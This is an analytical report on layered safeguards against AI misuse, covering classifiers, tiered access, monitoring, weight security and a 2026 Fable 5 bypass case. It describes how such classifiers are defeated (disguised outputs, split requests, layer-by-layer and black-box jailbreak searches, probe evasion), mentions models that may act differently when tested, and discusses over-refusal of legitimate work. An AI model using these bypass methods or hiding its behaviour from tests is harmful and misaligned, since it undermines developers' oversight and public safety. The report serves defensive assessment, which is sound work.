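The comparison makes safety training look weaker than it would on ordinary traffic, because the testers expected plain requests to fail and wrote their prompts to get around refusals. They also changed some questions so much that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail, which is probably why the first figure is so low. The table still suggests that the classifiers provided nearly all the protection against skilled people trying to get around refusals.

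In later tests, Anthropic found a weakness in this design. The output classifier saw the reply without the prompt, so an attacker could get the model to disguise its answer. Attackers could also scatter a request through harmless-looking text to get it past the input classifier. Such disguises can make the model less useful to the attacker. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

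Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the reply together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used about 50% more compute, so they added a check that needs less compute in front of it. In the final version, this check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model computes anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic on to the full classifier.

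The researchers counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
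| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly needs the least compute. The evidence that it is the hardest to break is weaker, because a system no better than the first would still have had about a 12% chance of showing at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the third system or the final one, but experts outside the program found some for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

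### Attacks on layered filters

Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks will together stop all but one attack in 1,000 only if they fail independently. An attacker may be able to defeat them one at a time.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this on a system they built from open-weight models, with one classifier checking the main model's input and another checking its output. They made the classifiers strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. Three standard attacks never succeeded on a set of clearly dangerous requests, but an attack that targeted each layer in turn succeeded 71% of the time. A version of that attack developed on a similar system, without access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time. Commercial classifiers are probably stronger.

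The UK AI Security Institute's automated attack did work on commercial classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that finding a universal jailbreak took about $330 and 660,000 queries for the classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and $210 and 800,000 queries for GPT-5's input classifier. The attacking program received only whether the classifier had flagged each query. The researchers got past the models' own refusals with a simple jailbreak that a person had found, which again suggests that the classifiers were harder to defeat.

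The low price is somewhat misleading because designing the attack took months and the researchers used accounts that were exempt from bans. An ordinary customer who set off so many alarms would probably lose the account long before the search finished. Davies and colleagues conclude that developers need to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, in addition to checking exchanges one at a time.

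### Identity checks and tiered access

A classifier often can't distinguish a network's defenders from its attackers when they ask for a working exploit, because both may send the same request. A developer can instead check who is asking and give vetted customers more freedom.

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mythos partners in cybersecurity got the model without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic planned a separate program for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. By November, Anthropic was taking applications for Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programs for cybersecurity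 and the life sciences.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how three levels of access handle similar requests. The default GPT-5.5 declines to write an exploit for a published vulnerability to test whether a fix works. The version for verified defenders writes the exploit but won't run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is for specialized work such as authorized break-in tests, will run an exploit against a live server. OpenAI says its safeguards still block verified defenders from malicious activity such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

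Fable and Mythos are the same model, but GPT-5.5-Cyber has had extra training, mainly to make it more permissive. Some of the difference in what OpenAI's models will do for different customers therefore comes from safety training.

OpenAI and Anthropic at first differed in how many people they trusted with powerful cyber tools. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's widening program with Anthropic's, which gave only about 40 organizations access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI has since restricted its strongest tools too. In August, it divided its Daybreak security program into Blue and Red tiers (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In September, it said it would release Astra broadly but limit its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to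 Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber first to a small number of approved customers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*).

Vetting fails if an approved employee turns malicious or a criminal steals an approved account. OpenAI requires its most trusted individual users to turn on stronger account security, and organizations can instead confirm that their staff use phishing-resistant logins. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company also trained that model to stay within the scope researchers set, so safety training is still useful at the highest level of access. It might stop a careless tester from attacking the wrong server, but it should count for less as a defense against a thief who lies about having permission.

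### Limits on the programming interface

An API lets software send requests automatically, and its features can make an attacker's search much easier. McKenzie and colleagues note that some APIs report the model's scores for each token, and some let the caller write the beginning of the reply. An attacker can use the scores to judge how close a failed attempt came, and can write the beginning of the reply to exploit refusals that depend on the first few words. Some developers also offer their moderation classifier as a separate service, which lets an attacker practice on that layer alone.

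A developer can remove these features or reserve them for vetted customers, though researchers use token scores to study how confident a model is. It can also limit how many requests an account sends. At 1,000 a day, the 660,000 queries used against Claude's classifiers would take one account about 22 months. But an attacker can open more accounts, and some honest businesses need to send far more than 1,000 requests a day.

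Choosing error messages is harder. The attack that succeeded 71% of the time relied on knowing which layer had blocked a request, so a developer can make such attacks harder by using the same message for every block. Hiding the block entirely would slow an automated search more, but Anthropic tells Fable users whenever the older model answers in its place. That seems right, because a chemist who gets a poor answer should know that it didn't come from the model they chose. The developer can then count how often each account triggers such a message.

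### Monitoring, records and bans

Monitoring can reveal patterns that a single exchange doesn't show, such as an account that triggers the weapons classifier 50 times in an hour. The developer can then warn the customer, restrict the account or close it. Suppose a classifier blocks half of an attacker's 660,000 queries and the developer closes each account after 100 blocks. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, and opening them without attracting attention would probably cost far more than $330.

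Anthropic relied on this combination when it released Fable 5. A bounty program had produced no universal jailbreaks in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

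Attackers can evade monitoring by spreading their work across accounts, companies and weeks, or by using stolen accounts that look legitimate. A ban also can't take back an answer the attacker already has. Monitoring therefore works better against projects that need hundreds of answers than against someone who needs just one.

Detecting a slow attack also requires records. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic and requests made through other companies' platforms. It said it wouldn't train new models on these records, would log every time a person looked at them, and would delete them after the 30 days in almost all cases.

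### Repairing a weakness quickly

When someone reports a jailbreak, the developer can train a classifier on the attack and variations of it, check how many harmless requests it blocks, and deploy it. For example, Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 in June 2026 blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

*Rapid Response* (Peng et al., 2024) tested how much a defense could learn from one example of each jailbreak strategy. The best method cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for attacks similar to the examples, and by a factor of more than 15 for attacks that differed more. A developer that learns of one jailbreak method can therefore often stop close variants, but should expect less protection against an attacker who makes larger changes.

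This approach is limited because the developer has to learn about the jailbreak first, and criminals who find one have good reason to keep it secret. Stored traffic helps because the developer can search it for earlier uses of a newly discovered method. If the developer deletes records after 30 days and a criminal began using the method two months ago, the records of the first month are gone.

Responding quickly also takes staff. Anthropic promised to begin preliminary measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. An assessor can test such a promise by having the developer run a drill with a staged report and measuring the time from the report's arrival until the repair reaches every hosted copy.

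### Keeping the weights from thieves

These layers all work only if the attacker has to use the developer's service. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the layers.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organization RAND, sets out five levels of security, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
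|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort or attacking many targets at once |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought a company would probably need help from the national security community to reach the highest level. A developer may describe its own security as well below that level. When Anthropic raised its protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it said they were meant to stop most attackers but not the most sophisticated ones, such as well-resourced states.

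One of Anthropic's measures was to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at a megabit per second. The limit gives the security team time to notice the theft, though it can slow down legitimate work and won't stop someone who walks out with a disk.

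Developers usually base a model's security on what it can do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in which a sufficiently dangerous ability triggers stronger protections. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. A promise to use "industry-leading security" doesn't specify any attackers. A developer that relies on classifiers to justify releasing a dangerous model also needs to argue that the attackers it worries about can't steal the weights.

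A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers. The copy might have none of the original's safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers also look for this kind of copying, and requests they flag go to Opus 4.8.

### Blocked work and lost privacy

A low rate of wrongful refusals can still affect many people. Suppose a service handles 10 million requests a day and its classifiers block 0.05% of them, which is 5,000 a day. If 50 of those requests are dangerous, the other 99% were blocked wrongly. The people wrongly blocked are likely to work in the same few fields, so the average over all traffic understates how often a chemist, for example, gets blocked.

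Fable 5 is a good example. Anthropic said the older model stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, but the company had deliberately set the system to redirect most requests about biology and chemistry. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the system redirected even a request to explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) to the older, weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." Anthropic said it was working to reduce these errors.

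Security defenders have a stronger complaint, because a refusal can delay their response to an attack. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, calls this the "safety penalty." In its main example, an OpenAI test agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, and switching to the open-weight GLM-5.2 delayed the company's response.

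Cisco Talos argues that attackers avoid this penalty because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is one case from a company that sells security products, and it doesn't show how many attacks the refusals prevented. But the argument is persuasive wherever open-weight models are nearly as good as restricted ones. In the exploit tests described earlier, the open-weight GLM-5.3 succeeded almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, so blocking a task on a hosted model does little to stop an attacker who can use GLM-5.3 instead.

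Tiered access can let defenders do much of the work a model would otherwise refuse, if they apply before they need it. A hospital with two security employees may never have heard of a verification program, and it would be hard for them to apply during a break-in. A developer could help by approving small organizations in advance, perhaps through the industry groups that already share warnings about attacks. Cisco Talos recommends measuring how often a model refuses a security team's requests, and suggests having another model ready as a fallback.

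The loss of privacy is harder to reduce because monitoring depends on seeing what people write. A law firm may have promised its clients that no outsider will keep their documents, and 30 days of storage could break that promise. Stored conversations and copies of customers' identity documents are also attractive to thieves. A developer can limit this loss by applying the longest retention and strictest identity checks only to its most dangerous models, and offering the law firm a less capable model with shorter retention.

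### What remains after release

The next table compares what each layer contributes against each kind of attacker access.

| Layer | Sends prompts | Plants text | Fine-tunes through a service | Holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Slows misuse | Makes an agent less likely to obey | Little, because customers can train it away | Nothing |
| Input and output classifiers | Main barrier on the subjects they cover | Can catch some planted instructions | Still work if the provider runs them on the altered model | Nothing, because the attacker can leave them out |
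| Identity checks and tiers | Control who gets the riskiest abilities | Nothing, because the attacker needs no account | Control who may fine-tune | Nothing |
| Interface limits | Slow an automated search | Little | Limit what and how much a customer can train | Nothing |
| Monitoring and bans | Catch repeated attempts | Can reveal strange tool calls | Can catch suspicious training data and use | Nothing |
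| Rapid repair | Stops known jailbreaks | Stops known injections | Works if it covers customers' altered models | Nothing, because the attacker can keep the old version |
| Agent permissions | Little against a request for dangerous advice | Main barrier | Little against a request for dangerous advice | Nothing, because the attacker sets the permissions |
| Weight security | Keeps the other layers in place | Keeps the other layers in place | Keeps the other layers in place | Prevents theft, but not release |
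| Filtered pretraining data | Removes some dangerous knowledge | Nothing | Makes that knowledge harder to restore | Makes that knowledge harder to restore |

Of the defenses in the table, only filtering still makes a model harder to misuse after it has been copied (last column), and the best evidence for this comes from small models and one subject. The table leaves out tamper-resistant refusals because developers' attempts to build them haven't held up well enough.

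The main decision for an open-weight model is therefore whether to release it. Toh and Jain propose that developers publish the weights of models for teaching, add restrictions as models become more capable, and never make the most capable ones available for download. They want public bodies to assign models to these levels because developers have a stake in the result. They haven't tested the proposal, and it would also limit the models available to defenders. Hugging Face could finish its investigation only because somebody had published a capable model.

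A developer can begin with a hosted service and publish the weights later, but it can't do the reverse. If the developer isn't sure how dangerous the model would be without refusals, hosting it first allows time to find out while the other layers still work.

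## Deciding how much credit safety training gets

An assessor with test results for a model's safety training must still decide how much of the system's safety to attribute to it. That depends on how many attacks the training stops after the other layers have missed them, which can't be determined from a refusal rate measured on the model alone. Engineers at chemical plants and fuel depots have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, and their rules for crediting a safeguard are a good starting point.

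### How process safety credits a layer

In December 2005 a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, and the vapor exploded. Industry and the UK regulator then recommended layer of protection analysis for deciding how much overfill protection a depot needs. The analyst estimates how often something could start an accident, multiplies that by the probability that each safeguard fails, and compares the result with a target.

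Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example for the UK Health and Safety Executive. Staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, and there are 50 deliveries a year, so the error happens 0.25 times a year. An alarm, a check by a second operator and an automatic shutoff each fail one time in ten. With an 80% chance of ignition and a 3% chance of the calm weather that such an explosion needs, the expected frequency is:

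0.25 × 0.8 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000006 per year

Now suppose the accident starts because the tank's gauge sticks. The alarm takes its reading from that gauge, so it stays silent. Chambers gives the alarm no credit in this accident, even though it is as well made as before.

Analysts therefore credit only *independent protection layers*. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) defines these as safeguards that can stop an accident regardless of what started it or what any other layer does. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, from the consultancy Primatech, points out that a safeguard can qualify for one accident and not another. Safety training can likewise get different grades against different attackers.

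The British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3* (2003, since replaced) lists four characteristics of such a layer and sets a minimum risk reduction of 100-fold. The trade site The Petro Solutions lists the same characteristics but gives a tenfold minimum. The table applies the four characteristics to safety training and to a chemical weapons classifier that the same developer built from similar data.

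| Test | Safety training | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Specific: the layer exists to prevent one kind of accident | No, because the same weights also write code and summarize mail | Yes |
| Independent: nothing that defeats another layer also defeats this one | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Dependable: it works when needed, and its designers have dealt with both random and systematic faults | It always runs on a hosted model, but attackers keep finding systematic faults | The same weakness, though repairs are quicker |
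| Auditable: people can check it regularly | Testers can count refusals but can't inspect a rule | Testers can measure it alone and log each decision |

Failing the first test matters in practice because a developer that retrains a model to write better code may change its refusals without meaning to. The same retraining wouldn't change a separate classifier.

Independence is the hardest test for both layers to pass. The developer may have built them with the same list of forbidden subjects, the same collection of known jailbreaks and the same team of testers, so a request disguised in a way nobody anticipated could get past both. Some classifiers also share a component with the model. For example, a probe that reads numbers from inside the main model depends on that model, much as the alarm depends on the gauge.

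Alotaibi and Ahmed (*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, 2026) tested a probe of this kind on an older open-weight model. The probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, scoring 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But it blocked none of the prompts from their automated attack, which shifted the model's internal numbers into the range the probe classifies as harmless.

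Engineers can estimate how dependable a fuel tank alarm is from past equipment faults, because nobody is waiting for the alarm to break so they can overfill the tank. Attackers do look for weaknesses in safety training, so its measured failure rate applies only to attackers who are about as skilled and persistent as the testers.

Process engineers disagree about how much credit to give protection layers that are only partly independent. Primatech advises crediting only one layer from any group that a common cause could defeat. Guidance written after Buncefield, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), lets a company credit two functions that run on the same controller if a detailed analysis shows they are independent enough, though it notes that some companies refuse to as a matter of policy. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk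 analysis* argues that assuming independence may be too optimistic, but that ignoring a partly dependent layer is too pessimistic. For safety training, the way to settle how much credit to give is to measure its overlap with the other layers.

### What overlap does to the arithmetic

Suppose testers send 1,000 attacks to each layer separately. The safety training lets through 20% of them, or 200, and the classifier lets through 2%, or 20. If the two layers fail independently, the training misses a fifth of the 20 attacks that beat the classifier, so four get through both:

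0.20 × 0.02 = 0.004, or 0.4%

If every attack that beats the classifier also beats the training, all 20 get through, which is 2%. The training cuts successful attacks by a factor of five in the first case and not at all in the second, although the training's own failure rate is 20% in both. The training could also be better at stopping the attacks that the classifier misses, so that fewer than four get through, but an assessor shouldn't assume this without evidence.

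Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the cases in between. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures, the share of attacks that beat both layers is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

With failure rates of 20% for the training and 2% for the other layer, the share of attacks that gets past both is 0.004 + 0.056*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their failures. At a correlation of 0.1, about 1% of attacks get through, half as many as without the training. At about 0.29, the training stops no additional attacks. Many people would call 0.29 a weak correlation, so an assurance that two layers are "only weakly correlated" isn't enough.

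A developer can count how many of the 20 attacks that beat the classifier also beat the training, without estimating the correlation. If 12 do, the training reduces successful attacks by a factor of 20/12, or about 1.7. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that 60% share runs from 36% to 81%, so the factor could be between 1.2 and 2.8. If the 20 attacks are variations on three methods, that range is too narrow.

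None of these figures applies to someone who has downloaded the weights, because that person can remove both layers.

### How much the failures overlap in practice

The closest published measurements cover other pairs of safeguards. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent's proposed action should go ahead, using 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did, so adding the second judge only halved the failures. Pairing one of the judges with a set of fixed rules worked much better, even though the rules alone missed 13.4%. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both, about what independent errors would produce.

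Yang's results suggest that safeguards built in different ways overlap less, which is a reason to expect more from permission rules behind a trained model than from a second model. They also show that improving one layer's score may not help the system. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by about a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. Nobody adapted attacks to these checks, and someone who could read the rules could write an action that none of them matched.

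Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards, including a classifier, two probes and a cautionary system prompt, around two older chat models and used attackers who adapted to try to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests. Whenever the measurements were precise enough to compare, more attacks got through the assembled system than estimates based on each layer's separate results had predicted.

Part of the overlap came from the requests. Even with no safeguards, two runs of the same attack tended to succeed on the same requests (a correlation of 0.62), and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. If attacks on some subjects succeed more easily regardless of the defense, an assessor should measure overlap separately for each subject.

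The classifier's effectiveness depended on the attack. It cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but another attack, given a thirtieth of the search budget, still succeeded 19% of the time. An assessor therefore can't combine a classifier's result against one attack with the training's result against another.

Neither study isolates the effect of refusal training, and the earlier results from Anthropic's first classifiers don't include a test with a model that had no safety training. A developer with a helpful-only version of its model could run that test. Testers would attack the full system, then the same classifiers around the helpful-only version, changing their methods freely each time. If the full system takes 30 hours to break and the other takes 25, the training has added five hours.

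### From hours to risk

Whether five more hours of work matters depends on who wants the answer and how long they would keep trying. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do harm from those that rest on safeguards, and safety training matters only in the second kind.

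The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for evaluating safeguards. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The safeguards listed include measures that keep attackers out and measures that keep the other safeguards working over time. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or review it.

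*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Refusal training is one of six safeguards, alongside classifiers, identity checks, account bans, payments for reported jailbreaks, and fast repairs.

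Skilled testers try to get the system to fulfill a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each tester has fulfilled after each hour of work. Frequent bans would interrupt the testing, so the testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time that a ban would have cost them. The results feed into a formula for the expected harm per year:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

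Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage if one succeeds. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards add jailbreaking time to every request, so attackers need longer to reach the same chance of success.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows where safety training enters the calculation. Suppose 20 novices a year begin an attempt, and those who persist long enough have a 10% chance of success.

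| What the attacker can use | Weeks needed | Share who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 50 | 1% | 0.02 |
| Assistant with safety training and classifiers | 30 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Assistant with classifiers only | 25 | 8% | 0.16 |
| Assistant with no safeguards | 10 | 30% | 0.60 |

Releasing the protected assistant adds 0.08 successes per year, or one every 12 or 13 years, and the developer has to decide whether that is tolerable given the damage a success would cause. Without the safety training, the expected number of successes would be 0.16 instead of 0.10, so the training is credited with reducing it by a factor of 1.6.

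Most inputs to such a model are expert guesses. If the experts are wrong by a factor of ten about the number of attempts, the estimate of total risk is wrong by the same factor. The factor by which safety training reduces that risk doesn't change, because the number of attempts cancels out, but this factor still depends on how many people would persist. An assessor can therefore be somewhat more confident in the training's relative contribution than in the total.

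Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. One is that attempts are independent, when a jailbreak posted online would help every attacker at once. They handle this by simulating a sudden universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, so a developer that promised to respond within a month would act in time. This argument works only for harm that takes weeks of help from the model, and they say the case is hard to make where a few answers are enough.

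Their assumption that a model's behavior in tests represents its behavior after release has also become weaker. They made it partly because models in 2025 didn't seem able to fake good behavior reliably enough to get through safety testing. By July 2026, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) were calling models' ability to undermine control a major challenge to safety testing, and asking for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test might refuse more often during the test than with real users.

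The case also doesn't cover experts, states or anyone who holds the weights, so a low estimate for novices doesn't justify giving safety training credit against those groups.

### Grades by attacker access

Safety training doesn't deserve the boundary grade against any of the four kinds of attacker access.

| Attacker access | Grade for safety training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts | Defense-in-depth measure, where classifiers or monitoring also cover the subject | It slows attackers, but skilled people keep finding jailbreaks |
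| Plants text | Defense-in-depth measure, where software outside the model limits the agent's actions | It makes obedience rarer, but the attacker can try thousands of inboxes |
| Fine-tunes through a service | No credit | The attacker can train the refusals away |
| Holds the weights | No credit | The attacker can remove the refusals and keep the result |

The conditions in the first two rows matter because on many subjects no classifier or monitor backs up the training, so nothing limits the damage when it fails. In those cases, the assessor should record no credit and ask whether the company could tolerate the model answering anyone who asks. The company probably could for insulting poems but not for advice on poisoning a reservoir, so it needs another layer of protection against giving such advice before release.

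A company that fine-tunes a model for its own customers can restore the first grade by testing the fine-tuned model, because those customers can only send prompts. The same is true of a product built on open weights, such as the hospital chatbot described earlier.

When harm involves no attacker, the assessor should count the training's benefit in the estimate of how often accidents begin, and credit permissions and backups with limiting them. The guidance for fuel depots warns against assuming that an operator whose mistake starts an accident will respond correctly to the alarm. Similarly, if a model starts deleting files that nobody asked it to delete, its training has already failed, so the assessor shouldn't also credit the training with stopping the deletion.

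The separate grades don't give the system's total risk. In the fuel tank example, Chambers considers five ways for the accident to begin. The worst alone would require a further 60-fold reduction in risk, but all five together would require about a 220-fold reduction. A developer that assesses only the most worrying attacker can underestimate the total risk in the same way.

### Writing the judgment down

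Many organizations keep a risk register, which lists each risk, what they are doing about it and who is responsible. An entry for safety training might look like the one below, which uses the invented test of 1,000 attacks.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Safety training stops at least 19% of attacks that get past the chemical weapons classifier |
| System | Hosted assistant, model version 4.2, classifier version 7, no web access |
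| Attacker | One skilled person with an ordinary account and up to 80 hours, who can only send prompts |
| Evidence | Test of November 2–20, 2026: ten testers who knew both layers wrote 1,000 attacks; 20 beat the classifier, and 12 of those also beat the training |
| Grade and credit | Defense-in-depth measure; a factor of 1.2 |
| Expiry date | February 28, 2027, or the first retest trigger |
| Owner | Head of product security, who can restrict the service without further approval |
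| Fallback | Within four hours, send all chemistry questions to the older model and search stored traffic for the attack |

The credit is a factor of 1.2 instead of the measured 1.7 because the entry uses the lower end of the confidence interval to be cautious. A factor that small hardly affects the decision to release the assistant, and the company now knows it is depending on the classifier. If the company wants to rely more on the training, it has to run a larger test or improve the training on attacks the classifier misses.

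The owner needs the authority to use the fallback without waiting for a meeting. The fallback also shouldn't rely on the model's refusals, since the company will use it when those have failed.

### When to test again

CCPS includes management of change among the core attributes of a protection layer, which means that someone reviews every modification before it takes effect. For safety training, the following events should end the entry's validity and trigger a retest:

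- A new model version, including one the company didn't ask for. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of questions and received answers from Opus 4.8 in 50 of them. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a field naming the model that had answered. A company that buys access to a model should log that field and compare it with the register.
- Fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests, in which the company repeats its earlier safety tests to see whether anything has become worse.
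- Compression, which usually means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This slightly changes the numbers that produce the refusals, and a test of the original doesn't show whether the compressed copy still refuses.
- New tools, data sources or permissions. An assistant that gains web access can read planted text, so the company needs a new entry for that attacker as well as a retest of the old one.
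- A change to another layer. Retraining the classifier changes which attacks reach the model, so the measured overlap no longer applies.
- A published bypass, or one for sale. In the worked safety case, testers keep searching the internet and black markets after release, and the developer buys a jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay.

The expiry date covers the case where none of these happens. Even if the model is the same in February as it was in November, attackers will have had three more months to learn how to get past it.

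## Judging a reported bypass: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

Others may act on a reported bypass before the developer has finished testing it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a reported bypass of Claude Fable 5 was, and Anthropic withdrew the model for almost three weeks. The report concerned all of Fable 5's safeguards, not only its safety training. But the disagreement was largely about whether to treat those safeguards as a security boundary, which has to hold, or as defense in depth, which attackers will sometimes get through.

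### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyberdefenders. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities after it had refused a direct request. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone, according to Fortune (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy met with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and that President Trump approved restrictions soon afterward, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

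At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model, even inside the United States. US export rules count giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export wherever that person is. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, says the US had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

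On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. Officials may have thought that knowing who the users were made up for having fewer safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### What the Amazon report showed

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties, has given the fullest public description of the report. Anthropic had given her the report and asked for her opinion. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models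 to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned the output into scripts that test the fixes.

Moussouris says the reported bypass isn't a bypass. Defenders need a model that can fix a bug, explain why the fix matters and write a test to confirm it works. She argues that a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

She argues persuasively that the work is useful, but its usefulness doesn't determine whether anyone bypassed a safeguard. Fable 5 declined a task under one description and did much of it under another. That is a bypass even if the task was harmless, though then the safeguard probably shouldn't have blocked it.

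Anthropic's description of the technique changed during June. Anthropic first told officials that the technique didn't demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). By June 30 it was calling the technique a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and it disclosed that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This code may be one of the scripts that Moussouris describes as tests, since running an exploit is one way to test a fix. But Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 list writing exploits among the high-risk activities its classifiers should block, so this part of the report best supports the government's concern.

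Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

If those tests are right, the researchers' results would not have helped an attacker much, but they don't show what the technique could do on harder code. The vulnerabilities in the report were already known or planted, so weaker models could be expected to find them. A worried official would want to know whether asking Fable 5 to fix a program could also reveal vulnerabilities that only Fable 5 can find. An assessor could test this by trying the same wording on code whose flaws the weaker models missed.

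### The government's reasons

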